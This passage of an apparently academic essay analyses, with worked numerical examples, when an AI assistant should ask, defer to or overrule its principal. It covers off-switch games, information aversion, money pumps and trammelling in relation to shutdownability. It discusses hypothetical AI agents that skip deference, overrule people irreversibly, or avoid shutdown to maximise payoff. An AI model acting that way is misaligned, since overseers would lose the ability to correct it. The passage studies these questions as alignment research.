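| Below 0.25 | Above 0.75 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | A, B, ask | A, B, ask | Ask |
| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | A, B, ask | A, B | Ask |
| Above 0.6 | Below 0.4 | A, B, C | A, B | C |

Below 0.25, asking is better than either setting, because neither setting can be worth more than 0.75. The assistant doesn't need a tie-breaker, since its decision rule already requires it to ask.

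When c is between 0.25 and 0.5, asking is one of the tied options. It is best if P(E) is between c and 1 − c, while A is best above that range and B below it. An assistant that asks whenever it is undecided is therefore choosing an option its rule permits. It would also ask under Levi's security test, because asking guarantees at least 0.5, while A and B each guarantee only 0.25.

When the cost of asking is above 0.5, E-admissibility rules out asking, because the better of A and B is always worth at least 0.5. Maximality still permits asking up to a cost of 0.6, since neither setting is better than asking under every distribution in the credal set. If the assistant can toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, maximality also rules out asking above 0.5, and Gamma-maximin then recommends the coin toss instead of asking.

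An assistant that asks only to break ties ignores all this. Even if asking reduced the value by 0.7, it would still ask the client to choose between A and B. Asking would then be worth 0.3, which is 0.2 less than a coin toss and 0.1 less than leaving the server alone.

Errors lower the value of asking, just as c does. If the client names the wrong setting with probability ε, whichever pattern occurs, asking is worth 1 − ε − c. With a 10% error rate, asking beats every other option only if c is less than 0.15.

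The value of asking depends on whether the answer can change the result, not on whether the tie is exact. If the assistant knew that P(E) was 0.5, A and B would tie exactly, but the client's answer would still raise the expected value from 0.5 to 1. Asking is pointless when A and B are two names for the same setting.

A single answer may also apply to several decisions. If ten servers have the same traffic, a question with a total penalty of 0.7 adds only 0.07 per server, and asking once is again the best option. But answers can go out of date. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) models a series of rounds in which the human's preferences may change, and the assistant responds to what the human does in each round.

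### A principal who knows less than the agent

So far the human has known everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets each side have information the other lacks. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

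| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

Always deferring to the person is not the best policy, even though the person is perfectly rational and has the same goal as the AI. The AI can safely run legacy code without deferring because the worst outcome is a loss of 1. Modern code can crash the computer, and only the person knows whether it will.

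Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it has no useful information that the human lacks. If the human has nothing to add to what the AI knows, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often. In another version of the example, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI may have written either of two scripts.

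| | Script 1 | Script 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the person sees the whole number, the AI should run script 1 without asking and ask only about script 2, for an average of 4/3. The best policy is then to run the code in every case except script 2 on version 1.0, which loses 5. The person can block script 2 on version 1.0 and allow it on version 1.1, but the person and the AI can achieve this policy only if the AI doesn't ask about script 1.

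One remedy is for the AI to tell the person what it knows. If it can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is again an optimal policy. The server assistant should therefore include its traffic data when it asks the client to choose a setting, though this helps only if the client can understand the data, and reading it makes the question take longer to answer. If the AI can communicate only part of what it has observed, it won't necessarily defer more, and in some games letting it send a richer message makes it ask less.

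These results concern the policy with the highest payoff, but that payoff may leave out some of what people care about. Garber and colleagues point out that an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise such a payoff may still be concerning. A client might reasonably accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 in order to approve every deletion.

### When the principal can't decide either

The client may know all about the traffic and still be unable to choose. Suppose A is faster, B is more private, and the client can't say how much speed is worth how much privacy. In Benavoli and colleagues' vector model, the human keeps the status quo unless the new option is better on every count. If A and B each involve a trade-off against the status quo, C, the client will refuse both when the assistant proposes them in turn. The result is the same as under inertia, except that the client has had to answer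 two questions.

The model also includes a human who can't tell two options apart because their values are too close. This human returns both, and the model subtracts a small penalty from the value of each because the answer is imprecise. The assistant is left with the same two options.

Asking the client may be worthwhile even if the client has no information to add. Ruth Chang argues that people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, and that the commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before. A company that decides to put privacy first then has a reason to prefer B, but the assistant can't make that commitment on the company's behalf.

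This argument is more persuasive for a choice of career than for a server setting, which most clients won't see as expressing who they are. Someone who doubts that commitments create reasons could still think the client is entitled to decide. But people often hire an assistant so that they don't have to make this kind of decision, so a client who is entitled to choose may not want to be asked.

The assistant should therefore accept "I can't compare them" and "you choose" as answers. It also needs a fallback for when it gets one. Suppose the client knows the traffic with probability q, and the assistant will otherwise toss a fair coin. Asking is then worth

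q + 0.5(1 − q) − c = 0.5 + 0.5q − c

so it beats tossing the coin straight away only if c is less than q/2. If there is an even chance that the client knows, the question is worth asking only if it costs less than 0.25. The assistant can get more out of the same message by also asking what it should do the next time the client has no view.

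## Whether an agent with imprecise beliefs will want the principal's answer

The case for asking the client has so far depended on the assistant being able to use whatever answer it gets. This can safely be assumed of an agent that maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution. But an agent with a credal set may be less able to choose after hearing an answer than before, so it may prefer not to ask, even when asking has no other drawback.

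### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that is sure to update by Bayes's rule. Bradley (the defender of maximality) and Steele illustrate this with two urns in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). Urn X contains only black marbles and urn Y only white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

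| | Urn X | Urn Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

An agent that must decide without knowing the urn can get at most the higher of the two averages, which is 1. If it learns the urn first, it bets if the urn is X and declines if it is Y, for an average of 1.5.

In general, suppose the agent will receive exactly one of several signals S. Then

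Σ p(S) max E(f | S) ≥ max E(f)

where each maximum is over the available options f. The left side is the value of deciding after the signal, and the right side is the value of deciding now. The proof is short. The option that is best now will still be available after any signal, so the best option at that point is worth at least as much. Averaging over the signals gives the inequality.

Information is free in Good's sense only if it leaves the agent's options and the utilities of their outcomes unchanged. Someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* can reasonably refuse to hear who did it, because knowing would spoil the book. Neth points out that asking a principal a question may also fail this condition. When Rob proposes a hotel, the proposal might change what Alice wants.

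The off-switch game's argument for deference is close to Good's, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to his theorem. If an agent doesn't satisfy Good's assumptions, we need another reason to expect it to want the principal's answer.

### How an answer can widen the range

An agent with a credal set normally updates by applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in the set separately. Evidence can move these distributions further apart as well as closer together. In *dilation*, the range of probabilities for some event gets wider whichever signal the agent receives.

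In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) uses a puzzle about a painted coin. Jack knows whether some event E is true, and you don't. He paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which is heads. If E is true, he writes "E" on the heads side and "not E" on the tails side. If E is false, he swaps the labels. He then tosses the coin and shows you the label that lands face up. If you see "E", you learn only that either the coin landed heads and E is true, or it landed tails and E is false.

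Now add a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Suppose p, the probability of E, is between 0.1 and 0.9, and the toss is independent of E.

1. Before seeing the label, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 under every distribution, so the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.
2. The label "E" lands face up with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.
3. If it does, the probability of heads becomes 0.5p / 0.5 = p. If "not E" lands face up, the probability of heads becomes 1 − p.
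4. In both cases, heads now has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the bet is worth between −0.3 and 0.5.

A Gamma-maximin agent declines the bet after seeing either label, because declining is worth 0 and the bet's lower expectation is −0.3. The agent can foresee this, so looking at the coin is worth 0 to it. Betting without looking is worth 0.1, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to look. Philosophers call this *information aversion*.

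A principal's answer can have the same structure. Suppose a client replies "the second one", and the assistant has no idea whether the client's list of settings is in the same order as its own. Most people would treat the reply as useless and carry on as before. Bradley and Steele likewise object that anyone sensible would ignore unhelpful evidence instead of paying to avoid it.

The agent avoids looking because it applies Gamma-maximin to the whole credal set, not because of any single distribution in it. An agent that was sure p was 0.9 would bet after "E" and decline after "not E", for an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it would want to look. At p = 0.5 the label makes no difference. By Good's theorem, an agent that held any one distribution in the set, and used it for the later decision too, would be willing to look. But Gamma-maximin judges each option by its lowest expected value across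 the set, and the distribution that gives the bet its lowest value depends on the label. After "E" it is p = 0.1, and after "not E" it is p = 0.9, so the agent would decline the bet in both cases. Given that it would decline, betting without looking has a higher expected value than looking under every distribution in the set.

### What the later tie-breaker costs

Under maximality and E-admissibility, the agent may either bet or decline after seeing the label, so the value of looking depends on how the agent chooses between them.

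| After looking, the agent | Value before looking | Change from betting without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Declines by default | 0 | −0.1 |
| Tosses a second fair coin to decide | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Bets | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bets only if it sees "E" | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.25 to +0.15 |

An agent that breaks ties by inertia will decline by default if the status quo is not to bet. Levi's security test also favors declining, because the lowest expected value of declining is higher than that of betting. An agent with either tie-breaker would therefore pay as much as the Gamma-maximin agent to avoid looking, even though its main decision rule does not require it to decline. Choosing by coin toss would halve the loss, and always betting would remove it.

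Bradley and Steele prove that maximality and E-admissibility always permit an agent to accept free evidence. Both rules may also permit the agent to pay to avoid the evidence, but they never require it to. Gamma-maximin sometimes requires this. Bradley and Steele think that a theory of imprecise beliefs can't do better. A rule that ranks every option but violates independence will sometimes make an agent refuse free evidence.

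Their proof treats the agent's later choice as unknown, so the agent might do anything its rule permits. This makes the rule very lenient. For the committee member with p = 0.9, looking at the painted coin could be worth anything from −0.15 (betting only after "not E") to 0.25. Maximality then permits the agent to pay up to 0.25 not to look, although the bet is worth only 0.1. An agent that pays 0.2 expects to end up 0.1 worse off than if it had looked and declined the bet.

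The result also depends on the agent not knowing how it will choose when undecided. If it knows that it will decline the bet whenever it is undecided, looking is worth exactly 0 under every distribution. Paying 0.05 not to look and then betting is worth 0.05 under every distribution, so maximality requires the agent to pay. Bradley and Steele recognise a version of this problem, in which a committee that knew it would settle later disagreements by Gamma-maximin would agree not to learn. A software agent with a fixed default can usually predict what it will do, so its designers can't rely on the result.

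An agent can instead keep the option it would have taken without the signal, and switch only to an option that is better under every distribution after the signal. Whatever it sees, its choice is at least as good as the original one under every distribution. Averaging over the signals, as in Good's proof, shows that looking at the signal can't lower the agent's expected utility under any of the distributions. This is a mild form of resolute choice, and with maximality it works on any finite menu. With E-admissibility it can fail when there are three or more options, because that rule sometimes rejects an option even though no single alternative is better under every distribution.

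This default is still a kind of inertia, but the agent sticks with what it was going to do, which may be quite different from doing nothing; in the painted coin case, it means betting.

### Trusting a better-informed self

Molinari argues that agents with imprecise beliefs can value evidence even if they would sometimes pay to avoid it. On this account, an agent values evidence if it defers to the version of itself that has seen the evidence, as a patient might defer to a doctor.

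The obvious definition of such deference doesn't work. It requires your range of probabilities for heads, given that your informed self has a certain range, to be that same range. You already know that your range will widen after you see the painted coin, so you would have to adopt the wide range now, even though you know the coin is fair.

Molinari instead defines deference by the bets an agent would accept. Under a principle called *Strong Total Trust*, if you suppose that the expert finds a bet desirable, you find it desirable too. A bet is desirable if it has a positive expected value under every distribution in the credal set. A weaker version requires only that you don't find the opposite side of the bet desirable.

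A sealed box can also illustrate the strong principle. Suppose you have two options, and the box contains whichever one your informed self definitely prefers, or option 1 if your informed self has no definite preference. Strong Total Trust means that you prefer the box to option 1 whenever there is some chance that the two differ. Molinari proves that an imprecise agent trusts its informed self in this way, provided that none of its distributions rules out any possibility.

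The proof is consistent with the calculation for the painted coin, because there the informed self never has a definite preference. If betting is the default, the box always contains the bet and is worth 0.1. If declining is the default, the box is worth 0. Molinari's result guarantees only that the box is no worse than its own default. An agent that would have bet can therefore trust its informed self's preferences and still do worse with the box, if its informed self declines when undecided.

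Strong Total Trust also applies to other experts, including a client. Molinari describes three scientists, each of whom gives a different one of three hypotheses a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. You want to defer to whichever scientist is most accurate, but none of them is certain of being the most accurate. Strong Total Trust allows you to defer in this case, while a stricter principle that requires you to adopt the expert's whole set of beliefs does not. Most principals are like these scientists, since they may know more than the agent without being sure that they do.

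However, Molinari proves only that agents trust their own informed selves. An assistant might trust the judgment it would have after reading the client's reply and still think the client is wrong. The result is also limited to choices between two options, and Molinari acknowledges that supporters of Gamma-maximin may reject the definition of a desirable bet.

### When handing over beats listening

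Imprecise beliefs don't cause this problem when the answer settles the question. In the original off-switch game, where the human never errs, waiting for the human does at least as well as acting or switching off in every possible state, so a Gamma-maximin robot has no reason to avoid waiting. The painted coin causes the problem because the meaning of its label depends on something else the agent doesn't know.

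The question is harder when the client's answer may be wrong. Suppose the client names the right server setting 60% of the time, whichever traffic pattern occurs. As before, P(E) is between 0.25 and 0.75, leaving the server alone (C) is worth 0.4, and there is no coin. Committing to follow the client's answer is worth 0.6 under every distribution.

Now suppose that it listens to the answer and then decides for itself. If the client names A, Bayes's rule puts the probability of E between

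(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

and about 0.82. A's lower expectation is therefore 0.33, which is less than 0.4, so a Gamma-maximin assistant leaves the server alone. It does the same if the client names B. Hearing the answer is then worth only 0.4, which is no better than not asking. The assistant follows the advice of its own accord only if the client is right at least two thirds of the time.

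An agent with a single probability distribution never does worse by hearing the answer and keeping the decision than by handing the decision over because, as Neth explains, deferring takes away an option. But under Gamma-maximin, the assistant in the server example does better by handing the decision over, because it would otherwise fail to use helpful advice.

The default that removed information aversion doesn't help here. An assistant that uses maximality and has already picked B would be willing to hear the client's answer, but if the client named A, it would still keep B, because A isn't better under every distribution.

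### Neth's doubts about deference

Imprecise beliefs are one of several reasons why Neth thinks AI agents may not defer. Some decision theories give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. An agent that follows such a theory may avoid evidence because it gives extra weight to the chance of being misled. Designers could refuse to build such agents, but many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity themselves and may want their assistants to be as well.

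Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Exact updating is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, so real systems have to approximate it. An advanced agent may also realise that its own updating could malfunction. Neth argues that if an agent gives this any probability at all, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information. In the example with two urns, suppose the agent has a chance η of reacting backwards, so that it bets on Y and declines on X. Learning the urn is then worth

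1.5(1 − η) − 0.5η = 1.5 − 2η

so the agent should refuse to learn it if η is above 0.25. A smaller chance of error is enough when the information is worth less.

Neth's other main objection is that answers can be misleading, so a confident Rob can do better by booking the hotel without asking. Engineers may be able to fix a noisy microphone, but people also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Making Rob assume that nobody misleads it would be a poor solution, because Rob would then do badly at tasks that require a realistic view of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

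Noise in the principal's answer doesn't by itself make it harmful to listen. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's theorem to uncertain evidence, for agents that update on it in a suitable way. The danger arises when the agent has to obey the answer, or when it listens and then overrules it. Whether the agent is right to overrule the answer depends on its prior, the beliefs it started with. Neth thinks giving an agent the right prior may be as hard as giving it the right goal, and the off-switch game was supposed to make such precision unnecessary.

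Neth argues that we have no good reason to expect such failures to be rare, and that a single one could be irreversible. For example, a confident AI might go ahead with a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Proofs of deference rely either on strong assumptions, which may not hold for real agents, or on weak ones, which don't guarantee much.

### Precise learning about incomplete preferences

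Benavoli and colleagues reply to a list of objections that closely matches Neth's. On imprecise beliefs, they distinguish between how a robot learns and what it learns about. A robot can use a single probability distribution to learn about a person whose preferences are incomplete. In one demonstration, the robot starts with a precise prior over two hidden utility functions. It then sees 100 choices in which the person may select several options from a menu, and recovers both functions well enough to account for those choices.

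Their other replies are more mixed. They accept that updating is hard to compute, but their simulations suggest that approximate methods are much better than ignoring uncertainty. The simulations are good evidence about typical performance, but they don't restore the guarantee that Neth says is missing. They also argue that people have no reason to lie to a robot that is trying to give them what they want, but this argument doesn't cover self-deception or robots that serve several people. They agree that how an agent should keep updating its beliefs over time is still an open problem.

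Learning with a single distribution prevents dilation, since there is no range of probabilities to widen. But incomplete preferences can still produce information aversion. Suppose an option is equally likely to gain 10 on speed and lose 1 on privacy, or the reverse. It gains 4.5 on average on each, so a robot that compares averages would apply it. If the robot first learns which of the two will suffer, the option no longer beats the status quo on both. A robot that keeps the status quo when undecided would then forgo the average gain of 4.5 on each, so by its own reckoning it would rather not know.

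Asking the client has the same effect, because the client would refuse the option in either case. Acting at once therefore dominates deferring when judged by averages, but not in either case taken separately. The robot's reason for not asking is that a large gain in one case makes up for a small loss in the other, a trade-off the client has declined to make.

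## Whether tie-breaking leads to losses over a series of choices

An agent that doesn't ask the client, or gets no usable answer, has to break ties itself, usually more than once. Even if every choice in a series is permissible, the agent can end up with something worse than it had at the start.

### The money pump

The three bets are on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7. X pays 1 on heads, Y pays 1 on tails, and Y+ pays 1.1 on tails. Under maximality, the agent prefers Y+ to Y and has no preference between X and either Y or Y+. In this example, the agent holds Y+.

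1. A trader offers X in exchange for Y+. The agent may accept or refuse.
2. If it accepts, the trader offers Y in exchange for X. Again it may accept or refuse.
3. If it accepts again, it holds Y, which pays 0.1 less than Y+ on tails and the same on heads.

Decision theorists call this a money pump, because the trader can repeat it. The next round takes the agent from Y to X and then to a bet that pays 0.9 on tails. An agent that accepts every permitted swap can lose 0.1 in each of six rounds. It then refuses, because X is better under every distribution than a bet that pays only 0.4 on tails. If the swap stayed permitted however much the bet worsened, the losses could continue indefinitely.

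Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls this pump *non-forcing* because the agent may refuse at either step. That makes it a poor scheme for the trader, who may end up having only swapped X for Y+.

The loss can also happen without a trader. Suppose the server assistant is running setting B with a discount for existing users. It switches to A one week and back to B the next, and by then the discount has lapsed. Each switch was permissible, but the client now pays more for the same setting.

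### How the tie-breakers compare

The same three bets can also give the agent a chance to gain. Suppose it starts with Y and can swap Y for X, then X for Y+. If it keeps Y, it misses out on Y+, which it prefers to Y.

| Tie-breaker | Starts with Y+, can move to X and then Y | Starts with Y, can move to X and then Y+ |
|---|---|---|
| Pick afresh at each offer | Ends with Y+, X or Y | Ends with Y, X or Y+ |
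| Keep the status quo | Ends with Y+ | Ends with Y |
| Refuse anything worse than an option already given up | Ends with Y+ or X | Ends with Y, X or Y+ |
| Choose a permitted plan at the start and keep to it | Ends with Y+ or X | Ends with X or Y+ |

Bewley's inertia protects the agent from the loss but also keeps it from the gain. Looking ahead doesn't fix this by itself. The plan of going from Y through X to Y+ is better than keeping Y under every distribution, so an inertial agent that compares whole plans would take the first step. But once it holds X, X is the new status quo, and Y+ isn't better than X under every distribution, so the agent stops there. If it can foresee this, it has no reason to leave Y. It reaches Y+ only if it treats the plan, rather than the bet it currently holds, as its status quo.

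Under the third rule, the agent keeps a list of the options it has given up and refuses anything worse than an item on the list. If it has given up Y+ for X, it can keep X but can't then take Y. This is easy to program, but an assistant that handles each job in a separate session, with no shared log, can't follow it. The rule also depends only on past choices, so it doesn't help the agent find the route to Y+.

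An agent can avoid losses in both cases by choosing a plan at the start, provided it knows which offers are coming. It can also avoid them by looking ahead and ranking the bets by one distribution from the credal set, but that removes the gap between X and Y too.

### Planning ahead and backward induction

A decision tree is a diagram of a series of choices, with a branch for every option and every chance event. An agent can use the tree to list all the complete plans, each of which covers every choice it might face, and apply its decision rule to the list. It can also use *backward induction*, where it works out what it would do at the last choices, deletes the branches it wouldn't take, and moves back a step at a time.

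An agent that maximises expected utility with a single distribution does equally well whether it compares whole plans or uses backward induction, and backward induction is less work. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, describe a small tree with twelve plans. With a precise probability, backward induction leaves only four of them to compare. In large trees, listing every plan is impractical.

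When the last choice is a tie, though, the agent doesn't know which branch to delete. In the money pump, it can't tell whether giving up Y+ will leave it with X or with Y. Gustafsson argues that it should be cautious and keep Y+, because swapping might lead to Y, which is worse, and can't lead to anything it prefers to Y+.

This caution stops the original pump but exposes the agent to another. Suppose the agent again holds Y+ and will receive up to four offers. Accepting any offer ends the series, and if the agent refuses all four, it keeps Y+ and pays nothing. Working backward from offer 4 gives the following results.

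| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X less 0.01 | Y+ | Either |
| 3 | X | Y+, or X less 0.01 | Accepts |
| 2 | Y+ less 0.02 | X, because it would accept offer 3 | Either |
| 1 | Y+ less 0.01 | Y+ less 0.02, or X | Accepts |

At the first offer, the agent pays 0.01 to keep a bet it already had. Here its own reasoning requires it to pay, and Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete.

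An agent that plans to refuse every offer, and does so, keeps Y+ without paying anything. So does an agent that knows it breaks ties by keeping what it has, because it can predict that it would refuse offer 4 and so has no reason to accept any of the others. Caution is sensible only for an agent that can't predict how it will break ties. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break the later tie, and replies that the argument for caution makes no assumption about what the agent expects. This reply is hard to accept for software, because if the code guarantees that the assistant will keep Y+ at offer 4, the danger it is paying to avoid doesn't exist.

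### Regret after the coin has landed

Gamma-maximin gives every option a number, so the original pump does not work on an agent that uses it. The lower expectation is 0.33 for Y+ and 0.30 for both X and Y, so the agent keeps Y+. The agent runs into difficulties once it can toss a coin.

In the server example, with P(E) between 0.25 and 0.75, the agent prefers a fair coin toss between A and B, which guarantees an expected 0.5, to leaving the server alone (C). The guarantee exists because A does well in exactly the cases where B does badly, so the chance of getting one offsets the chance of getting the other. Once the coin has selected A, nothing offsets A's bad case any longer. The agent now ranks its options as follows:

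- apply A, as the coin selected: 0.25
- leave the server alone: 0.40
- toss the coin again: 0.50

The agent would rather toss again, and it will still prefer to do so after the next toss. If it loses 0.01 with each toss and looks only one step ahead, it will keep tossing and never apply a setting. After twenty tosses it has lost 0.2 and still prefers another toss to C.

An agent that uses backward induction avoids the loop but loses the benefit of the coin. Suppose it can toss at most ten times. After the tenth toss it would choose C whatever the coin selected, so the tenth toss is pointless. That makes the ninth pointless too, and so on back to the first. The agent therefore takes C immediately and gets 0.4, although tossing once and following the result would have been worth 0.49 after the fee.

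Such an agent may even pay to have its later choice taken away. The decision tree that Kikuti and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld offers two versions of a bet that pays 1. The first costs 0.4, and a coin decides whether the agent wins if E occurs or if it doesn't. The second costs 0.35 and lets the agent see the coin before it chooses to bet on E, bet against E or take a sure 0.4.

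With a fair coin, the automatic bet is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10. The flexible one is worth only 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05, because the agent knows it will take the sure 0.4. If it could trust itself to do what the coin selected, the flexible bet would be worth 0.15. (Kikuti and colleagues let the chance of heads be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5, which makes the two bets tie at 0.05.)

People don't always want to toss again. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself, but once the coin selects Abigail, she is happy for Abigail to have the treat. Gustafsson explains this by fairness, since Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her mother favouring her. This explanation doesn't apply to the server assistant, which valued the toss for a guarantee that ended when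 the coin landed.

Maximality and E-admissibility don't create a conflict between the plan an agent starts with and its later preferences. Suppose maximality permits a plan f at the start, but the agent later prefers to switch to g. Then g is better than the rest of f under every distribution, given what the agent has learned. If every distribution gave the agent some chance of reaching that point, the plan "follow f until that point and then switch to g" would have beaten f under every distribution from the start, so maximality would have ruled f out. Under E-admissibility, a plan that is best under one distribution remains best under that distribution after the agent updates it.

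So after the coin selects A, an agent using either rule may still apply A, because keeping to the plan only breaks a tie. An agent using Gamma-maximin would have to act against its current ranking to keep to the plan.

### Whether it is irrational to remember

*Resolute choice* means making a plan and keeping to it, even when an agent deciding afresh would be permitted to choose something else. The memory rule is a modest version of this. Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is an implausible answer to money-pump arguments, and part of that reasoning also counts against treating the memory rule as a requirement of rationality.

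After the agent has swapped Y+ for X, it can keep X or take Y, and it has no preference between them. Y+ is no longer available, so its loss gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other. An agent that had received X as a gift would have the same two options, and nobody would think it irrational to take Y. Yet an agent that knowingly goes from Y+ to Y has clearly done something wrong. Gustafsson locates the mistake in the first swap, which the agent should regret because it gave up something it prefers to what it ended up with. The cautious rule is based on this view.

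Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In one, the agent follows its plan even when it would prefer to deviate. An agent using Gamma-maximin would need this version after the coin has landed, but Gustafsson considers it irrational because the plan no longer serves the agent's current ends. In another, the agent changes its preferences to suit the plan. Gustafsson counts that as a victory for money-pump arguments, because the agent had to abandon its original preferences to escape. The mildest version requires the agent to follow its plan unless it prefers not to. Gustafsson accepts that this requirement would block the argument for complete preferences. He objects only that deviating isn't irrational when the agent doesn't prefer the plan, which leaves open that keeping to the plan is rational too.

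A client who compares Monday's server with Friday's sees the same setting at a higher price. The point about sunk costs holds for the agent's reasons at the second offer, but the fact that the discount was already a sunk cost by Wednesday doesn't make up for the higher price.

Thornley replies that for a designed agent, it matters little whether resolute choice is irrational in this sense. Resolute choice only has to be possible, and it plainly is possible to make a plan and stick to it. If developers can train agents to do so, money pumps give those agents no reason to complete their preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy some axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Even a sound argument for the first claim doesn't establish the second.

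Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into irrational behaviour in even one possible situation, however unlikely, whereas a designer also cares how often the situation comes up and how much the agent would lose.

Thornley's reply is strongest for a program with a hand-coded tie-breaker, since keeping a list of rejected options takes only a few lines of code. A trained model may be able to keep to a plan but still not do so, so developers have to train and test for that behaviour as well.

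### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that incomplete preferences don't have to lead to such losses. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it has a choice. The agent that picks freely among X, Y and Y+ is not opportunistic.

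An agent that faces no uncertainty can easily avoid forced losses. It doesn't even need to look ahead if it uses Richard Bradley's strong maximality and its preferences are Suzumura consistent. To make the agent opportunistic, Petersen uses Dynamic Strong Maximality, which extends that rule to whole plans. How much Dynamic Strong Maximality achieves depends on how the agent plans.

- An agent that makes a fresh plan at every choice stays consistent with its earlier self. If it accepts a plan now, it will go on accepting it, and it will never accept something later that it would have rejected at the start. Plain Y fails this test because Y+ was available at the start. With chance events, the proof requires that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
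- An agent that uses backward induction can deal with a tie by solving the rest of the problem once for each tied option and then comparing the solutions. With strong maximality alone, it may still end up with a worse option than it could have had. With Petersen's rule it doesn't, and the condition on probabilities is no longer necessary.
- A resolute agent avoids these losses almost by definition, because it never leaves the plan it judged acceptable at the start.

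In these proofs, the agent has precise probabilities and only its preferences are incomplete, so the proofs apply more directly to a client who can't weigh speed against privacy than to an assistant that can't predict the traffic. For the assistant, the earlier argument about maximality supports part of the same conclusion. If the assistant starts with a maximal plan, it can keep to it without ever acting against a preference, and no other plan would have been better under every distribution.

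### Trammelling

If an agent has to rule out more and more options to avoid losses, it could end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling*.

Wentworth and Lorell's pizza committee did better once its members agreed to accept swaps they would otherwise have vetoed. John Wentworth's *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* makes the argument for a single agent. Suppose the agent holds Y half the time and can swap it for X, and holds X the other half and can swap it for Y+. If it accepts both swaps, it still ends up with X half the time, but the other half it has Y+ instead of Y. It therefore has a reason to commit to both. It would then give up Y for X and X for Y+, just as if it ranked Y+ first, X second and Y last.

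Petersen replies that Wentworth and Lorell's agent misses this gain only because it looks one step ahead and keeps its default unless it prefers something else. Other ways of choosing also avoid dominated plans, so avoiding them doesn't require complete preferences.

This reply doesn't fully answer the worry. In the discussion of Petersen's post, one reader points out that an agent with a route from Y through X to Y+ must take the first step, since it isn't permitted to end up with Y. The agent therefore reliably leaves Y for X, despite having no preference between them. Petersen answers that the agent still has no obligation to choose Y+ over X. Wentworth objects in the same discussion that Petersen's rule only moves all the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

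The disagreement is partly about whether to look at the options available before the first move or at what the agent does afterwards. Another example from Petersen, with numbers from the coin bets added, illustrates this. Let X+ be a bet that pays 1.1 on heads. The agent first chooses between Y and X+, then between Y+ and X, and keeps both chosen bets.

| First choice | Second choice | Chance of heads at which both choices are best |
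|---|---|---|
| Y | Y+ | Below about 0.476 |
| X+ | Y+ | Between about 0.476 and 0.524 |
| X+ | X | Above about 0.524 |
| Y | X | None |

An agent that plans ahead rules out only the last pair, because it pays 1 for certain while X+ and Y+ together pay 1.1 for certain. The agent may take any of the other three pairs, and an observer could explain whichever it takes by a single opinion about the coin. But no single opinion would make all three pairs acceptable, so the agent's preferences were incomplete when it made its plan.

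The tie-breaker then determines whether the gap remains visible. An assistant that always picks the same plan will seem to have a settled view of the coin, but if it picks one of the three plans at random for each new job, no single view can explain its choices.

The length of the series the agent plans for also matters. An agent that treats its whole working life as one decision tree picks a plan only once. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, when gaps come from imprecise beliefs, E-admissibility can then leave only policies that fit one probability distribution. This supports Wentworth's objection, because the agent can choose which distribution to act on but then behaves like an agent that believes it.

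In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thornley accepts that an agent avoiding a money pump acts as if it had completed its preferences. In the original pump, it behaves as though it were indifferent between Y+ and X and preferred both to Y. Thornley doesn't think this threatens shutdownability.

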